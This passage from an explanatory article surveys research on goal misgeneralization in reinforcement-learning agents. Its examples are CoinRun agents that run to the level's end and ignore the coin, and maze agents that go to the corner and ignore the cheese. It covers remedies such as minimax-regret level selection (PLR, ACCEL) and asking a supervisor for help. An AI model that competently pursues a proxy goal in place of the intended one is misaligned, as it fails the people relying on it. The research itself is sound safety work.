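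More deaths would also lower the count of goal misgeneralization, which includes only runs that reach the end. But deaths would have to be very common to explain a threefold drop, so most of the drop is probably due to a change in what the agents pursue.

A designer who discovers the problem late might train the finished agent further on random-coin levels. Brown and Young's maze experiments are a reason for caution, because their agents still valued features of the first goal after a second stage of training. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences. A random-coin stage would also share a lot with ordinary CoinRun, because running right still collects more than half of the coins.

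### Coins in the last fifth of the level

DeepMind's replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. The researchers picked the coin's horizontal position at random between a starting point and the end, in steps of a tenth of the level's length, and let the coin drop onto the nearest solid surface. They trained agents on different ranges of positions and tested each agent on every range, averaging over ten random seeds and 1,000 episodes.

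Agents trained with the coin only at the end of the level scored poorly when it could be elsewhere. They earned almost the same reward when the researchers made the coin invisible, so they probably collected coins only by accident. This is better evidence that they were indifferent to the coin than the comparison with the original baseline, which the standard agent had slightly beaten.

Agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere. They had never seen a coin in the first 80% of a level, so the training levels didn't have to cover every position the coin might take.

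The maze agents trained with cheese in a corner region generalized less well than the CoinRun agents and kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This may be because the maze agent sees the whole maze and can easily tell whether the cheese is near the corner. The CoinRun agent sees only its surroundings, so a coin halfway through the level looks much like a coin near the end. Nobody has tested this explanation.

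DeepMind's team replicated the failure with a different training algorithm (V-MPO), a network with memory, and almost 100 million training levels. The failure is therefore not specific to PPO, and an agent can ignore the coin even if it can remember seeing one.

### Why a high average score is not enough

The first theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues concerns training with few distinguishing levels. For example, if returns run from 0 to 1 and α, the share of distinguishing levels in training, is 1%, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly may score zero on all of those levels and still lose at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore keep this policy.

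The same policy can lose far more at test time. If a share $\beta$ of the test levels are distinguishing, and the policy's return is more than $C$ below the best possible return in each of them, its average loss is more than $\beta C$. If $\beta$ is 100% and $C$ is 0.9, a policy that lost at most 0.01 in training loses more than 0.9 at test time.

The average can even favor the wrong policy. In this invented example, the best possible return is 1 in every level and α is again 1%:

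| Policy | Return on ordinary levels | Return on distinguishing levels | Average in training | Largest shortfall in any level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the corner | 1.00 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Goes to the cheese, but a little slowly | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so it favors the policy that goes to the corner. Training that minimized the largest shortfall in reward would instead favor the policy that goes to the cheese.

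### Training for the worst mix of levels

The shortfall in the last column is called regret. For a policy π in level θ, it is the best return that any policy could get there minus the return that π gets:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

For a mix of levels Λ, regret is the average over the mix. The minimax expected regret objective imagines an adversary that sees the policy and chooses the mix on which it has the most regret. Training then looks for the policy whose regret is smallest against that adversary:

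$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)$$

If a policy ignores the cheese, the adversary would choose levels with the cheese far from the corner. It could choose them however rare they are in the original training mix, as long as they are possible.

The second theorem says that if a policy comes within ε of the best value of this objective, it also comes within ε of the best possible return on the test levels, whatever their mix. The proof is short:

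1. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy could play every level as well as possible. Its regret would be zero for every mix.
2. The best value of the objective is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on the adversary's mix.
3. No other mix can give the policy more regret than the adversary's mix does. The regret on the test levels is therefore also at most ε.

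Conversely, any policy that comes within ε of the best return on every possible mix is within ε of the objective's best value. An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee only in proportion to how far it falls short of perfect.

The first step fails in a game like CoinRun, where the agent sees only part of the level. If two levels look the same at first but require different moves, no policy can play both perfectly. For such games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker version, in which the policy's loss on the test levels can exceed ε by as much as the difference between the unavoidable regret on the worst mix and the unavoidable regret on the test levels.

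An adversary that chose the levels with the lowest returns would not work, because it would choose unsolvable levels. These give zero return but also zero regret, since no policy could do better. When the researchers tried a return-minimizing adversary in their corner-cheese task, about 80% of the levels it collected were unsolvable for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. Agents trained this way did badly on all kinds of levels.

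### Three grid worlds

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek's team built simplified versions of the maze and key games. A mouse moves through a 13×13 grid in which each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The agent receives the full layout as separate grids of zeros and ones for the walls, the mouse and each kind of object. The team trained it with PPO, using a network similar to the CoinRun agent's.

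- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the top left corner on ordinary levels and anywhere on distinguishing ones.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse earns a reward for the cheese and nothing for the dish. The two are in the same place on ordinary levels and in separate places on distinguishing ones. Reaching either ends the episode.
- In Keys and Chests, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The match with the definition is only approximate here, because the layout affects how much an excessive preference for keys costs.

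The researchers varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, needed these shares to avoid goal misgeneralization:

| Task | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% |

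The original experiments showed that agents can fail when α is zero. These results show that they can also fail when training contains counterexamples, which partly answers the objection that the CoinRun agent's training levels gave it no way to tell which goal was intended. With 200 million training steps and at most 128 steps per episode, an agent in the corner-cheese task played at least 1.5 million episodes. At α = 1%, at least about 15,000 of these had the cheese somewhere other than the corner, and the agent still went to the corner.

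A low score on distinguishing levels could also mean that the agent had lost its skill. So the researchers checked that the agents did well on ordinary levels, and they scored the agents' behavior on distinguishing levels as if the proxy were the goal. The agents that missed the cheese still reached the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, where the proxy is harder to define, the researchers measured the average number of keys the mouse carried, which was higher for the agents that earned less reward.

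### Making rare levels common

No computer can search every possible mix of levels for the worst one, so practical methods approximate the adversary. Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced this approach, called regret-based unsupervised environment design, in 2020 to make agents more skilled. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether two later versions could also correct an agent's goal.

The first is a robust form of prioritized level replay, or PLR. It keeps a store of 4,096 levels and alternates between two steps. In one, it draws new levels from the training mix, lets the agent play them without learning, and stores those with the highest estimated regret. In the other, it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their regret estimates. If the agent always goes to the corner, mazes with the cheese elsewhere have high regret and stay in the store, while ordinary mazes soon drop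 out. Distinguishing levels can then make up a much larger share of the agent's training levels than of the original mix.

PLR can reuse a rare level but can't create another like it. The second method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the levels the agent has just trained on. Each copy gets 12 small random edits, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square, and ACCEL stores the copies with high estimated regret. In the main experiments, the edits never changed the cheese's position relative to the corner or the dish, or the numbers of keys and chests. ACCEL therefore couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but it could produce many more from a single distinguishing level.

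In the corner-cheese task, every version of PLR and ACCEL prevented the failure when the share of distinguishing levels (α) was 1%, where ordinary training failed. Some versions also prevented it at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret values was the most effective combination, succeeding in all three tasks at every positive share the researchers tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000.

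None of the methods in the main experiments succeeded when α was zero, because there were no distinguishing levels to make more common. ACCEL could prevent the failure even then if its edits were allowed to move the cheese freely or swap the numbers of keys and chests. But the designer would then be making distinguishing levels available to the adversary through the edits.

In the corner-cheese task, the researchers tested one trained agent per method in 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents succeeded at more positions with better methods and larger shares of distinguishing levels, but with certain methods they still failed at some. A good average over random mazes can hide these failures.

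Selecting levels also takes extra computation, since the agent has to play levels just to measure its regret. In the two cheese tasks, a run took about 80 minutes with PLR or ACCEL and about 40 minutes with ordinary training. Running ordinary training for longer was not a good substitute, although in Cheese on a Dish at α = 0.1%, the agent gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At smaller shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did less to prevent the failure than 200 million steps with most of the other methods.

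### When the regret estimates are wrong

Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return in each level. In the grid worlds, the researchers could calculate this from the length of the shortest path to the cheese for the two cheese tasks. For Keys and Chests, they used a program to compare all 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect three keys and open three chests. Nobody can calculate the best possible return in most real tasks, so the researchers also tested an estimate of regret that needs no special knowledge of the task. It replaces the best possible return with the highest return the agent has achieved in that level.

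That estimate is too low if the agent has never played the level well. In a hypothetical Keys and Chests level with three chests, the agent might spend so long collecting keys that it never opens more than one chest. Its best return and its current average would both be about 1, so the estimated regret would be about zero, although the agent could have opened two more chests. The adversary would then have no incentive to keep the level, even though the agent needs to train on levels like it.

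In an ordinary level with ten chests, the agent sometimes does well by luck, which raises the record and therefore the estimated regret, so the level stays in the store. ACCEL worsens the problem by adding variations on these levels. With estimated regret, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests, and the errors harmed its performance even more than they harmed PLR's. With exact regret, ACCEL was the best method.

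The theorem still holds, because it assumes an adversary that can recognize high regret. But the experiment shows that high regret can be hard to recognize in practice. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal may never behave in a way that reveals how much reward it is missing, and this becomes more likely as the intended goal gets harder to achieve by accident.

### Why 2% was enough in CoinRun

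Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that the CoinRun experiment showed that 2% of distinguishing levels prevents the failure. The original paper says only that 2% greatly improved the result, and adamShimi read it as showing that about a third of the failures remained. A stricter standard of success in the grid worlds may therefore explain part of the apparent difference between CoinRun's 2% and the 10% that two of them needed. Langosco's team also tested no share between zero and 2%, so CoinRun's threshold is unknown.

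The number of counterexamples probably doesn't explain the difference. If the CoinRun agent played roughly 1.6 million episodes, 2% of its training was about 32,000 episodes. The grid-world agents played at least 1.5 million episodes, and more if they finished quickly, so at the same percentage they must have seen a similar number of counterexamples.

Accidental success may explain more of the difference between CoinRun and Maze. A CoinRun agent that ignores the coin still touches it in more than half of random-coin levels, so during training it often earns a reward with the coin in an unusual place. In Maze, the corner is about 12 steps from an average square and the grid has about 127 open squares, so a mouse heading for the corner would run into randomly placed cheese in only about one maze in ten. The mouse loses more reward by ignoring the cheese than the CoinRun agent does by ignoring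 the coin, but it has fewer chances to learn that reaching the cheese earns the reward.

The grid-world experiments also used a tenth of CoinRun's learning rate. In the two cheese tasks, the bonus for random behavior was a tenth as large too, which encourages less exploration. But Keys and Chests used the same bonus as CoinRun, and that task also needed about 10%.

Even within one task, the threshold depends on how the agent perceives its surroundings. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers deliberately made the dish more prominent by giving the agent six identical grids marking the dish's position and only one marking the cheese's. When they used only one grid for the dish, ordinary training worked fairly well even with very few distinguishing levels. Adding copies made ordinary training much more likely to fail but had little effect on PLR and ACCEL. The 1% figure for this task is therefore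 partly a result of using six grids, and neither 2% nor 10% is a safe rule for a new task.

### What the remedies assume

Moving coins, widening their range and selecting levels by regret all require that developers can produce levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy before deploying the agent. The reward must also be correct in those levels. Developers can use PLR and ACCEL without knowing what the proxy is, which is an advantage over moving the coin by hand.

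In CoinRun, both requirements are easy to meet, since a few lines of code can move the coin and the game still gives 10 points for touching it. *Goal Misgeneralization* argues that the first requirement will be much harder to meet elsewhere, because some background features always stay fixed during training, such as cheap clean water or the absence of a major war, and because designers often fail to vary the right features even for simple image classifiers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the second requirement can also fail, because designers may not have thought about what the reward should be in unusual cases.

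ACE still needs random-coin levels to learn from, but it doesn't need any reward in them. If no such levels exist before deployment, the remaining option is to make the agent cautious when something unfamiliar appears. *Goal Misgeneralization* suggests keeping several models that all fit the training data and deferring to a human when they disagree. However, a system that requires unanimous agreement may ask for help far too often.

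### Asking for help

Trinh and colleagues used a simpler form of caution. They let a CoinRun agent ask an expert to take over individual moves, but it was difficult to decide when the agent should ask. The expert was another agent, trained on random-coin levels, that stood in for a human supervisor.

The researchers first tried five triggers that made the agent ask for help based on its own uncertainty, such as when its most probable action had an unusually low probability. They set each threshold from the agent's behavior on ordinary levels, so this step didn't require any levels with a moved coin. With each trigger, the agent collected a larger share of coins than it did alone, even when it rarely asked for help, and the five triggers' results didn't differ significantly.

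The next two triggers were meant to detect unusual observations. The researchers trained a detector to map ordinary observations into as small a sphere as possible, so that anything far from its center would count as unusual. One detector took the game's image as input, and the other took the activity of the agent's network. The image detector was barely better than the uncertainty triggers, possibly because a coin covers so few pixels, while the network activity detector did better.

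But an agent that asked for help at random moments did significantly better than the agents using uncertainty triggers and about as well as those using the detectors. It asked throughout the level, when the expert could still steer it toward the coin, while the agents using uncertainty triggers mostly waited until they had reached the far wall. The experiments therefore show that an expert's moves are useful, but not that the agent can recognize when its goal no longer fits the situation.

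Trinh's team trained controllers on random-coin levels to decide which agent should move, and the results show how much better the timing could be. With a controller, the two agents collected the coin more often than with any other method, and more often than the expert playing alone. The expert therefore still made mistakes that the standard agent could help avoid, which is another sign that part of the gain from teamwork comes from skill. The controllers aren't a practical remedy, because anyone with the levels to train them could train the agent on those levels instead.

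The method also doesn't change the agent's goal. The expert's move replaces the agent's own for a single step, and the agent learns nothing from it, so it will run past the next coin unless it asks again. Trinh and colleagues suggest that future agents should learn from the help they receive, which would make each request a new training example with the coin in an unfamiliar place. They also left the supervisor's time out of the reward and reported results for different rates of asking, so a designer would still have to decide how many more coins the agent must collect to justify each request for help.

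### Describing the task in words

Another approach is to give the agent information about the goal that the levels don't contain. Giulio Starace investigated this in his 2023 master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Addressing goal misgeneralization with natural language interfaces*. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, he gave agents descriptions of the task in ordinary language to try to shift their inductive bias toward the intended goal.

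The standard training levels in CoinRun leave it ambiguous whether the goal is to get the coin or to reach the end of the level. The instruction "get the coin" resolves this only if the agent already connects the word "coin" with the object. An agent that learned the phrase from standard levels alone could just as easily take it to mean "run to the end", since doing that earned the reward whenever the phrase appeared. The agent would need another source for the meaning of the words, such as a language model trained on other text and images, or tasks in which coins and walls appear separately.
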